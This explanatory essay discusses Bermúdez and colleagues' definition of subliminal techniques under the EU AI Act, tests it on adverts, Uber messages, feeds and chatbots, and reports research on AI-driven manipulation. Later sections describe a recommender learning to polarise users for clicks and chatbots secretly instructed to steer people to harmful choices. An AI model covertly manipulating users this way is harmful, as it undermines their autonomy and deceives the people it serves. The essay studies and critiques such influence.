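# Juan Pablo Bermúdez on Autonomy and AI-Driven Influence

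## Who Bermúdez is, and the legal question behind his account

Juan Pablo Bermúdez is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies how people control their own actions and the limits of that control. He received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2016 and by 2019 was an assistant professor at Externado University in Bogotá, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Juan Pablo Bermúdez*, a visiting fellow profile. He later worked as a research associate at Imperial College London and is now a lecturer at the University of Southampton. Much of his research concerns self-control. In "The skill of self-control" (2021), he treats it as a skill and asks how people turn a general intention, such as eating better, into specific actions. "Temptation and Apathy" (2024) starts from studies suggesting that forcing oneself to resist temptation does little for long-term goals and can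 do harm. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists both papers. He has also led a project on self-control and poverty in the Global South. According to the University of Southampton's *Dr Juan-Pablo Bermúdez*, he is also building tools for designing AI that supports autonomy.

Bermúdez developed his account of AI-driven influence with six co-authors. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for design teams to tell which influence techniques put a person's autonomy at risk. Bermúdez and Rune Nyrup led the thinking and the drafting. Huawei Technologies funded the work. It sells AI products, so it has a stake in how far any ban on manipulative AI reaches. The proposal doesn't obviously serve that interest, since it widens the range of techniques a developer has to check. But readers should know about the funding, because one of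 the paper's four requirements for a good definition is that it should not burden companies too much.

The account uses four terms throughout:

- Influence is an intervention aimed at changing a person's beliefs, values, goals or behaviour. A friend who tries to talk you into joining a running club is trying to influence you.
- Autonomy is living and acting by values and beliefs that are one's own. A mother who decides, after some thought, that evenings belong to her children, and who then keeps them free, is acting autonomously.
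- Authenticity is the condition that those values and beliefs really are the person's own, and not the product of distorting outside influence. Her view of evenings is authentic if she reached it by reflecting on her life. A contempt for outsiders that a sect drilled into her as a child would not be.
- Guidance is the ability to steer one's actions by one's values and to correct them when they stray. She notices that she is reading work email at dinner, and puts the phone away.

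Authenticity and guidance can fail separately. A mugger takes away the victim's ability to act on their values without changing those values, while indoctrination changes the values themselves.

### The draft ban and its recital

A draft of the European Union's AI Act prompted the paper because it restricted the use of "subliminal techniques" without defining them. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, settled on its version of the text in November 2022, while the Act was still being negotiated. Article 5(1)(a) of that version prohibited selling or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The ban applied only if the system aimed to materially distort someone's behaviour, or had that effect, in a way reasonably likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

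It did contain a recital, a passage in the preamble of an EU law that gives the reasons for a provision. Recitals are not binding, but judges can use them to interpret unclear provisions. Recital 16 covered sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive. It also covered "other subliminal techniques" that damage people's autonomy or freedom to choose without their noticing, or that they notice but are "not able to control or resist".

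Bermúdez and colleagues take three ideas from that passage (autonomy, awareness and resistance) and try to show how they are connected. They start from the claim that people's control over themselves is already patchy. People pick up beliefs and interests without noticing, slip into habits they did not intend, and misjudge their own plans. They need awareness to repair any of this. They must notice that an action has drifted from their values before they can try to correct it, and even then they may fail. This is the reason for the demand that whoever influences people should give them the chance to become aware of the influence.

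The emphasis on awareness therefore has a legal origin as well as a philosophical one. A theory of manipulation that started from lying, for instance, or from taking advantage of someone's poverty, might have centred on something else.

### Why imperceptible stimuli are too small a target

The paper begins from psychology's fairly exact definition of "subliminal". A stimulus's intensity is, for example, how loud a sound is, or how bright or long a flash is. Above the objective threshold, the stimulus is strong enough to affect what a person does. Above the subjective threshold, which is higher, the person is aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus lies between the two. To identify one, researchers ask people whether they noticed anything and compare their behaviour with that of people who received no stimulus. If the exposed group behaves differently but reports noticing nothing,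 the stimulus was probably subliminal.

This yields the paper's Narrow Definition, under which a technique is subliminal only if the person does not notice the stimulus itself. When the European Commission first proposed the Act, it gave a hypothetical example of this kind, in which an inaudible sound in a truck driver's cabin pushes the driver to stay at the wheel for longer than is healthy or safe. In a real and more benign case, researchers sent drivers information about energy consumption through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The data suggested that drivers drove more economically on the routes with vibrations, even when they reported not being aware of them.

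Bermúdez and colleagues reject the Narrow Definition as a reading of the law for three kinds of reasons. The legal reason is that Recital 16 listed "other subliminal techniques" alongside imperceptible stimuli, so the drafters must have meant "subliminal techniques" to cover more than those stimuli.

On the scientific side, researchers agree that the effects of subliminal stimuli, if they exist at all, are much weaker than popular discussion assumes. The stimuli tend to leave no trace after about 100 milliseconds, and they appear to trigger an action only in someone who already intends to perform it. On that evidence, the truck driver's case is not very worrying unless the driver was already inclined to press on. The category is also hard to apply. One person hears a sound that another misses, and the same person may miss it when tired or distracted, so a stimulus is subliminal only for a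 particular person in a particular situation. Much of the research also relies on self-report, and people differ in how sure they must be before they say they noticed something.

The paper's main objection to the Narrow Definition is an ethical one, that it misses nearly everything people worry about. Uber, for example, has shown messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings" to drivers who were about to log off. The target is arbitrary, and the wording makes stopping feel like a loss. In a 2014 experiment on search engines, changing the order of the same 30 results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants did not realise that anyone had arranged the order. Advertisers can also tailor an advert to people's predicted personalities. In each case people can see the words or results, but may not notice the attempt to influence them or understand how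 it works. The paper therefore proposes a Broad Definition, which also counts a technique as subliminal if the person is likely to stay unaware of such things.

Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, draws on much the same science to reach the opposite conclusion, that the EU should drop the Act's ban on subliminal techniques. The modern fear of subliminal messages goes back to 1957, when James Vicary claimed that a hidden "eat popcorn" message in a film had raised popcorn sales by 57%. The experiment was a hoax. A 2004 meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of subliminal techniques, and Grady adds that perceptual thresholds vary too much between people for a general rule. EU law already prohibited subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, and Grady argues that a further ban would deter developers of harmless products, such as a watch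 that encourages people to exercise for longer. Grady would instead have companies disclose such techniques and would treat undisclosed ones as "high-risk" under the Act, which means conformity checks and monitoring.

So the two sides mostly agree about the laboratory evidence but disagree about whether the law was ever aimed at the effect studied in the laboratory. If it was, Grady is probably right that the ban had little to prevent. If it was aimed at hidden influence in general, the weakness of subliminal stimuli is a reason to look for the danger elsewhere, as Bermúdez and colleagues do.

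The industry worry gets stronger as the definition gets wider, however. Under the draft, a company that broke the prohibition faced a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover. If every system that affects a user's decisions might contain a "subliminal technique", every such system needs extensive checks, and some firms will decide not to build it. Bermúdez and colleagues accept this. Four of the seven returned to the problem that September in an opinion piece, *The AI Act needs a practical definition of ‘subliminal techniques’* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023), and offered their definition as one that catches problematic manipulation without overburdening regulators or companies. In the earlier paper, Bermúdez and colleagues had also said that they were writing guidance for ethical design, and that meeting it might not be enough to comply with the law.

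### The law as it stands

The final Act differs from the draft they were reading in several ways that matter here.

| | Council draft, November 2022 | Enacted Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Whose behaviour | A person's | A person's or a group's |
| Material distortion | No definition in the article | Appreciable impairment of the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken |
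| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant |
| Maximum fine for a company | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The words "manipulative" and "deceptive" came from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In their new description of distortion, the legislators kept close to the wording of the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and did not adopt the change Bermúdez and colleagues had wanted. That change would have extended the directive's test from informed decisions to autonomous ones, so that material distortion would mean a significant impairment of authenticity or guidance.

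The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding; only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading. The guidelines list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must place the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy one of the listed kinds of technique. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm, but nobody has to have intended the harm. In the Commission's example, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and steers them into excessive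 exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions.

The Commission reads "significant" in that list as covering serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. It tells authorities to weigh factors such as severity, duration, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. It adds that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, still finds the notion of significant harm ambiguous. A design technique can therefore be covert and bad for autonomy but still lawful under this article.

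In June 2026 the Parliament gave final approval to amendments to the Act, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes postponed deadlines for some obligations and a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, still lists harmful manipulation first among the nine prohibited practices. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the Act, and people can complain to the competent authority or go to court. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) describes these routes but reports no case under Article 5(1)(a), and no court has yet settled what "subliminal" means.

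When Bermúdez and colleagues were writing in 2022, "subliminal" was the only label in the article, so anyone who wanted to bring Uber's messages under the ban had to argue that they were subliminal. Now a lawyer can call them purposefully manipulative instead, so "subliminal" no longer has to cover them. The recital has also changed, which removes the paper's best textual argument for reading "subliminal" broadly. In the enacted version, the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the passage about influence that people are unaware of or cannot resist refers to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" instead of "other subliminal techniques", and the word "subliminal" is kept for stimuli that nobody can perceive.

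The Commission nevertheless reads "subliminal" broadly. Its guidelines define a subliminal technique as one that can influence behaviour while the person remains unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on decisions, values and opinions. This is nearly the same as the Broad Definition, although the Commission does not cite the paper at that point. Its examples are narrower than its definition. Most are flashes, masked sounds and hidden images, and only a couple, such as drawing a user's attention away from something, involve stimuli that people plainly perceive. The Commission lists highly persuasive messages tailored to an individual's data under manipulative techniques.

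The categories therefore overlap, and for most covert designs the choice of label will make no difference, because the other conditions are the same. But a broad reading of "subliminal" might still change the result for a system that nobody designed to manipulate but whose influence is hidden from its users. The word "purposefully" qualifies manipulation but not "subliminal", and the Commission would excuse incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

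## How to test whether an influence technique respects autonomy

Giving someone true and balanced reasons for a view is plainly acceptable influence, while threatening them with violence is plainly wrong. Much of what designers do lies between the two. To sort these cases, Bermúdez and colleagues start from the premise, which they regard as uncontroversial, that influence is a bigger ethical problem when it threatens a person's autonomy than when it does not.

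They argue that awareness matters because people cannot try to correct a drift from their values without noticing it. Much of what people do runs on habit and feeling, so guidance includes checking whether those habits still fit their values. Awareness matters for authenticity too, because people who never noticed what gave them a belief will find it hard, perhaps impossible, to examine it later. Anyone who tries to influence others should therefore avoid further weakening these already limited capacities. At the least, they should give people the chance to understand that someone is influencing them, how, and with what effect.

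To correct an action, people have to notice that it conflicts with their values, but not necessarily what caused the conflict. A shopper who came in for bread can resist the chocolate by the till without wondering who put it there. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) argues for a similar conclusion about nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any or much altering the incentives. It argues that a person may find a nudge easy to resist without being able to find out about it easily, so the link between transparency and easy resistance is weak at best. Bermúdez and colleagues could reply that knowing about an influence usually makes the conflict easier to spot. That is probably true, but it makes such knowledge a safeguard for autonomy rather than a strict requirement.

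### Three points of attack and three kinds of unawareness

In the paper's model of autonomous action, a person's values and beliefs shape their decisions, and their decisions produce their actions. Outside influence can interfere at each of these points. It can damage authenticity by distorting values and beliefs, as when a biased ranking of search results changes what someone thinks of a candidate. It can damage guidance by distorting decision-making without changing the person's values, and Bermúdez and colleagues place personality-based adverts and most digital nudges in this category. It can also damage guidance by acting on the action directly, for example through a brain-computer interface that compels a movement the person does not want.

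The Broad Definition follows from this model. A technique is subliminal if it aims to influence behaviour in ways that the person will probably remain unaware of, in at least one of three respects:

- the attempt: that someone or something is trying to influence them;
- the method: how the influence works;
- the effect: what it does to their decisions, or to the way they form values and beliefs.

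A technique is subliminal if it involves even one kind of unawareness. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers showed Facebook users different adverts for the same make-up retailer depending on their predicted personality. Likely extroverts saw "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and likely introverts saw "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matched adverts led to 50% more purchases, although other researchers have questioned the study's methods. A user could know that the advert was trying to sell her something, and even that it was making her want it, without knowing that the retailer had chosen the wording to suit her predicted personality. The technique would still be subliminal, even though she was unaware only of the method.

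The argument and the definition set different standards for disclosure, however. Under the argument, influencers owe people an opportunity to become aware, whereas the definition requires that people be likely to become aware. A paragraph deep in the terms of service offers an opportunity that almost nobody takes, so it might satisfy the argument and still fail the definition. The definition's standard is safer for a design team because a notice can easily fail to inform anyone. In the experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), few people detected an AI system's sales persuasion, and standard disclosure labels appeared insufficient. But the definition's standard is also demanding, since a company could explain its technique clearly on the same screen and still fail because its users are in a hurry.

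The word "aim" raises a different problem, since a machine-learning system that maximises clicks does not obviously aim at anything. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, observe that philosophers almost always treat manipulation as intentional. They cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who notes that it would sound odd to apologise for manipulating someone without realising it.

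Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by the philosophers who wrote the paper "Manipulative Machines", proposes that a behaviour counts as manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and if this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. In the post's example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and adverts that interest them. It learns to pair extremist videos with adverts for guns, because the pairing holds the attention of both sympathisers and people who find it repulsive. The engineer never intended this, but the algorithm meets both conditions, since it shows the videos partly because of their effect. A stranger who happens to look like a recovering drinker's former partner, and so sets off a craving, meets only the first condition.

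Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks the proposal moves in the right direction but objects that usually nobody can explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. Instead of looking for a manipulator's intentions, Graff would count online influence as wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it.

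Bermúdez and colleagues need some reading like this because their own examples of worrying influence include recommender systems that nobody designed to change people's tastes. Their decision procedure is already close to Graff's view, since it starts with whether a system has predictable influence and does not mention aims. The draft Act also covered systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. So a design team that sees a predictable influence should not be much reassured by having intended something else.

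### The decision procedure

Bermúdez and colleagues turn the definition into a series of questions for whoever designs or deploys a system. They do not apply the full series to Uber's message about a driver's next earnings target, but it is fairly clear how that test would go.

1. Does the system influence human decisions in predictable ways? A video-compression tool does not, and its designers can stop at this point. Uber's message does, since it encourages drivers to carry on working.
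2. Does it tend to leave people unaware of the attempt, the method or the effect? The team makes a separate awareness check for each, and failing one is enough for a yes. A driver may well see that Uber would like another trip out of them. Fewer will recognise that the wording makes stopping feel like a loss, which tends to motivate people more than the prospect of a gain. Some will not notice that they now finish later than they meant to.
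3. Does the technique significantly reduce the person's capacity for authenticity or guidance? This is how the paper reads "material distortion", and a mere change in behaviour does not count. A driver who decides every evening to go home, and every evening stays out because of an arbitrary target, has arguably lost some guidance. A single message probably would not do that.
4. If it does, what harm is likely? The team assesses the added risk to the person whose behaviour has changed and to anyone whom that behaviour affects. For Uber this would include tired drivers, their passengers and other people on the road.
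5. If it does not, the team keeps monitoring the system throughout its life, because the effect on users' autonomy may change as they go on using it.

A company can keep records of these steps as evidence that it took care, but it will have few means of answering the questions they raise. For step 2, Bermúdez and colleagues leave to future research how to measure whether people are unaware of an influence attempt, its method or its effect. They also say that mental harm remains a poorly developed concept in law, psychology and philosophy, which makes step 4 hard to complete for any system whose likely harm is not physical. They postpone the details of risk assessment and monitoring as well.

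A team could adapt the method psychologists use to study subliminal stimuli, comparing users who see a feature with users who do not. If the two groups behave differently and the exposed users cannot explain why, that would suggest the feature fails the check. Self-report was already a weakness in the laboratory research, and it would be less reliable here because asking "did anything try to influence you?" prompts people to think of something.

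Step 3 has no threshold for "significantly", and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation impairs autonomy at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) describes Sarah Buss's argument that it typically does not, because the target still makes a choice. The entry adds that manipulation may even support autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. Bermúdez and colleagues can answer Buss, because on their account an autonomous choice must also fit the person's own values. The abusive partner case is harder for them, because the friend's tactic may bypass the woman's judgement tonight and still bring her life closer to what she values. The procedure doesn't specify whether to measure impairment over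 an evening or over a year.

### Does the definition catch ordinary persuasion?

Most persuasion works in ways that its audience could not describe. Donors give more when a charity's appeal shows a photograph of one child than when it shows a table of figures, without knowing why. A candidate dresses up for an interview, although clothes tell the employer very little about how the candidate will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses dressing up to show that influence can be non-rational and still innocent. Under the Broad Definition, both cases look subliminal, because the audience will probably not notice the method.

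Bermúdez and colleagues accept some of this breadth. Their definition would cover a system that refines its messages through repeated A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, and then personalises them to find the most influential one. A health service that did this to an honest vaccination reminder would be using a subliminal technique. Bermúdez and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the definition is therefore too broad.

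They point out that many AI systems, such as those that optimise energy use or run industrial machinery, don't affect people's decisions. This is true, and the makers of those systems need do nothing further. But it doesn't help separate good from bad among the systems that do persuade.

They next reply that a "technique" is a method that predictably produces a certain result, so a feature that leaves only the occasional user unaware of its influence does not qualify. This narrows the definition only by excluding accidents. It still covers the charity's photograph, which works predictably on donors who are predictably unaware of how. The authors also use this reply to exclude most translation, face-recognition and credit-approval systems, arguing that users are not predictably unaware of how these influence them. That is hard to believe for credit approval, as few applicants could explain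 how a scoring model produced their result. A better reason to exclude credit-approval systems is that a lender who turns down an application is not usually trying to change the applicant's beliefs, values, goals or behaviour.

Finally, they note that the Act bans only those subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in potentially harmful ways. This reply narrows the ban but leaves the definition as wide as before.

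So the objection succeeds if the Broad Definition is meant to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, but it is much weaker if the definition is only used to select features for closer review. In that case, most of the moral judgment is made at step 3, which has the vaguest standard, and a company has to run awareness checks on nearly every persuasive feature it builds.

The method check would be less of a burden if it limited how much people have to know. Bermúdez and colleagues do not state such a limit, but their argument suggests one. Awareness matters because it helps people notice and correct a drift from their values, so they need to know only what would help them do that. Most adults already know that sad photographs are there to move them, so they can be on guard without knowing how the brain responds to faces. But they cannot tell by looking at an advert that a company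 chose it to suit their personality. On this reading, most familiar persuasion would pass the check, while personality targeting would still fail.

### People who are aware and still cannot resist

The draft recital also mentioned influence that people notice but cannot resist. Bermúdez and colleagues attribute such cases to incomplete awareness. They say a person may know about the attempt and still have less control because they are unaware of its method or effect.

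That explanation fits the make-up adverts, but not every case. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting who does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly what the marketers are doing and tries to ignore the adverts, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Zaire might miss the effect because it is gradual, but this is less plausible for Marianne, a moderate Republican in another of Klenk's examples. Marianne knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her and believes that the algorithm favours posts that do, yet she still becomes more resentful of the left and the media. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are similar everyday cases, since people can hardly fail to notice them.

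Bermúdez and colleagues concede that awareness is not enough to correct an action, and that some nudges still work on people who know about them. Michaelsen (2024) reviews the evidence for the second point in *Transparency and nudging* and finds it generally consistent. Yet under their procedure, a system that passes all three awareness checks skips the step 3 question about authenticity and guidance. An app that openly nagged its users until they gave in would pass. A team could close this gap by asking the step 3 question of every system that predictably influences decisions, whatever the awareness checks show. This would take more work, but companies could no longer treat disclosure as a complete defence.

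Rival accounts of manipulation handle such cases differently. The closest to the Broad Definition is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often define manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

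Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account is narrower than the Broad Definition in two ways. It requires the exploitation of a weakness, so it might not cover the vaccination reminder. It also counts an influence as hidden only if the person could not easily discover it by trying, so an easy-to-find disclosure would count in a company's favour even if nobody read it. But the account does no better with Marianne, because nothing relevant is hidden from her.

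Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car buyer sees through a salesperson's appeal to pride, the view implies that there was no manipulation, even though the salesperson behaved no differently. It also implies that victims may be at fault for not paying attention, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. The Broad Definition avoids the problem about the car buyer because "likely to remain unaware" describes how a technique usually works, not whether one customer notices it. It is more vulnerable to the practical worry, because a company that fails a check can add an explanation and keep the technique.

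Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons there may be to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later calls this indifference, because "careless" suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. On this view, the baby adverts are manipulative however much Zaire knows about them, if the marketers cared only whether the adverts worked. A teacher who picks a vivid example because it helps the class see the point is not manipulative, even if the class doesn't know why the example works. The account leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. Parents who use whatever works on a small child are manipulative, but Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

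To apply the Broad Definition, a team has to find out what its users notice, whereas to apply Klenk's account, it can check its own records to see what it selected for. If it tested twenty messages and kept the one with the most clicks, and nobody considered whether that message gave people a reason to click, the choice was indifferent in Klenk's sense. This is much easier to establish than what thousands of users were aware of, but it doesn't show how badly the message affected anyone, so it could not replace steps 3 and 4.

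In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) commented on the Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act. They recommended the Broad Definition, which had recently appeared, for "subliminal", with a separate check for each kind of unawareness. Unlike the original, their summary describes the definition as covering influence that people cannot resist, although its wording concerns only awareness. Their summary of material distortion also leaves out authenticity, though it mentions the capacity to act on one's values.

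The omission is odd, because elsewhere they insist that the law should protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. They argue that a system might change what people like now, and that the harmful behaviour might follow only much later. A team at the monitoring stage therefore has a reason to track changes in users' values as well as in what they do.

Franklin and colleagues used a different test for "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They asked whether the system gains a reward for changing people, whether it behaves as though it were planning to change them, and how little people know about the specific ways it does so. They warned that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can mislead, giving the guilt trip as an example.

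## Applying the test to recommender systems and chatbots

### Adverts, driver messages and search rankings

Bermúdez and colleagues identify which part of autonomy several real techniques might damage, but they don't take any of them through the whole decision procedure. The middle column of the table below gives their conclusions about three cases. The right-hand column goes further than they do by applying the awareness checks to each case.

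| Technique | Conclusion of Bermúdez and colleagues | Likely result of the awareness checks |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts matched to predicted personality | People may know about the attempt and the effect but not the method. Guidance is at risk. | Fails on method |
| Uber's earnings targets | Many digital nudges hide the attempt, the method and the effect. Guidance is at risk. | Fails on method, and for some drivers on effect; most can see the attempt |
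| Search results arranged to favour a candidate | People who don't know the method or the effect are less able to resist. Authenticity is at risk. | Fails on all three, since many participants did not notice that anyone had intervened |

In step 1, a team checks whether a system predictably influences decisions, so the quality of the evidence matters. Critics have questioned the study of matched adverts, and if the true effect were close to zero, a team could stop at step 1, even if the targeting were secret. The search experiment did not involve AI, but Bermúdez and colleagues worry that AI could strengthen the effect by identifying undecided voters and finding the order of results that sways them with the least chance of their noticing.

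### A feed that changes what people want

A recommender system can influence people without anyone choosing that influence. Bermúdez and colleagues cite studies suggesting that automated recommendations can change people's preferences instead of learning how to satisfy them. In an example Graff imagines, Alice opens a social media app one evening and scrolls past many photos of friends at parties. She starts to feel that she stays at home too much. Then an advert for concert tickets appears, and she buys two, for a band she only vaguely likes. The algorithm had learned that people like her tend to click on such adverts after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

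Step 1 is easy, because the company trains the algorithm to increase the time people spend on the app and the number of adverts they click. At step 2, Alice can recognise the advert as an attempt to influence her, but she is unlikely to realise that the photos before it helped to sell the tickets. She doesn't know the method, and the company's own engineers may be unable to explain it. She will probably think her dissatisfaction is her own judgement of her life, and so miss the effect. The feed arguably fails all three checks.

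Step 3 is less clear. One impulsive evening out is not a significant loss of autonomy. On Graff's account, though, people act autonomously only if their reasons fit their wider commitments and plans, and a feed like this encourages them to act on reasons unconnected to either. If Alice goes out like this every week, she may come to want a different kind of life. The feed may have distorted her values, or she may have discovered that she likes concerts. Bermúdez and colleagues accept that people's values can change for the better, but their procedure has no test for whether that has happened.

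Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer part of such a test. They study systems that learn by trial and error which sequence of recommendations earns the most reward over time, typically in clicks or "likes". The system has a record of the user's past responses but no direct access to the user's interests. Recommendations can alter those interests, which changes what the user clicks on later. A system rewarded for clicks over the long run can therefore learn to alter the user's interests, even though no one programmed it to represent them.

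Training produces a policy π, a rule that picks a recommendation for each state of the user's record. The same training would produce a policy π′ in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people come to like. "User tampering" occurs if π(s) ≠ π′(s) for at least one state s. A music app that plays more jazz because a listener has started choosing it would do so in both worlds, but an app that plays jazz because jazz lovers are easier to please later would do so only in ours. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so it also gives "aim" in the Broad Definition a usable sense for machines. But a company would have to estimate π′ from a model of its users, because it can't train its system on people whose tastes never change.

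Kasirzadeh and Evans's evidence that a system would learn to tamper comes from a simulation. They trained an algorithm on five artificial users, each with a set chance of clicking on an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. For the "strong left" user, the chances were 40%, 10% and 10%. The algorithm made 30 recommendations in a row. The simulation also included a simplified form of polarisation, based on earlier research on social media, in which seeing articles from the other side made users more likely to click on articles from their own.

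The algorithm learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarised and got what they already preferred. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. So in this simulation a company could have avoided tampering without losing many clicks, but training repeatedly produced it anyway.

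Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarisation effect in their simulation, so their result shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not whether real users respond this way or how strongly. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) cite the result as a finding that recommender systems readily promote polarised content, but a simulation of five users can't support that claim. To establish it for a real feed, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different rankings and track both their interests and their clicks for months.

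The harm a team has to consider at step 4 can be very serious. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) discusses the British inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended a great deal of material about depression and self-harm. The coroner found that she died from self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of material she had seen online. One page of images was titled "depression content you might like", so the images were openly presented as recommendations. It would have been much harder for her to see their effect on her over time.

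### An opinionated writing assistant

The 2023 paper does not discuss chatbots. Buijsman and colleagues do, but their concern about chatbots is that people become dependent on them. Their example of hidden influence by a language model is an AI writing assistant, which they use as evidence that people can take on a system's opinions without noticing.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it suggest text in favour of social media to about half of this group and text against it to the others.

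People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people without one. Convenience explains some of this, since the assistant had more influence on those who finished quickly, but the difference remained among people who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media agreed that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant.

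The assistant predictably influences what people write and think, so the awareness checks apply to it. Participants knew that software was suggesting text, but only 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when they matched the participant's own view, and 30% when they did not.

These figures show a gap in the Broad Definition, which depends on whether a person is "likely to remain unaware" but gives no threshold for "likely." If a technique fails when more than 50% of people are unaware, the assistant fails with both groups, because 90% of the people who already agreed with it and 70% of the other group did not notice the slant. If the threshold is 80%, it fails only with the first group. A design team has to choose a threshold and decide whether the technique must pass with each group of users separately.

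The order reverses on the effect check. When the assistant shared their view, 34% of participants thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% when it did not. People accepted fewer suggestions from an assistant that disagreed with them, so some of those who reported no influence were probably right, and the lower figure does not by itself show less awareness. The grouping is also imperfect, because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their initial views only at the end, when the assistant had already shifted their answers slightly.

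At step 3, the result is hard to call a significant loss of authenticity. Jakesch and colleagues think the shift was probably temporary and no greater than advertising ordinarily produces. Under the procedure, the team would therefore proceed to monitoring.

Buijsman and colleagues are more worried about years of use. They argue that people can judge whether a change in their values fits who they are only if they can become aware of it, and that unnoticed changes may add up. They consider this worse than damage to competency, which sometimes recovers once the AI system is gone, because someone whose values have changed may not notice and may resist changing them back. The argument is plausible, but the experiment measured opinions on one topic after a single session, so it can't show how quickly such shifts accumulate or whether deeply held values would move as easily as opinions about social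 media.

### Persuasive and companion chatbots

A chatbot can pursue a hidden goal throughout a conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about either purchases or emotional problems. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three chatbots. One was neutral, one had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, and one had the same instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics.

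In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version of the chatbot, and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial dilemmas, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative versions. The paper gives two figures for the neutral version in these dilemmas, 28% and 36%, both well below the manipulative versions' rate.

More than three-quarters of participants still called the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the emotional dilemmas, fewer than 10% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. In the financial ones, 13% did so with the simpler version and 29% with the version that used tactics. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions, and it's unclear whether the chatbots pass a 50% threshold. The results do suggest that a team shouldn't look only for known manipulative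 tactics, since the simpler chatbot changed about as many decisions and aroused less suspicion.

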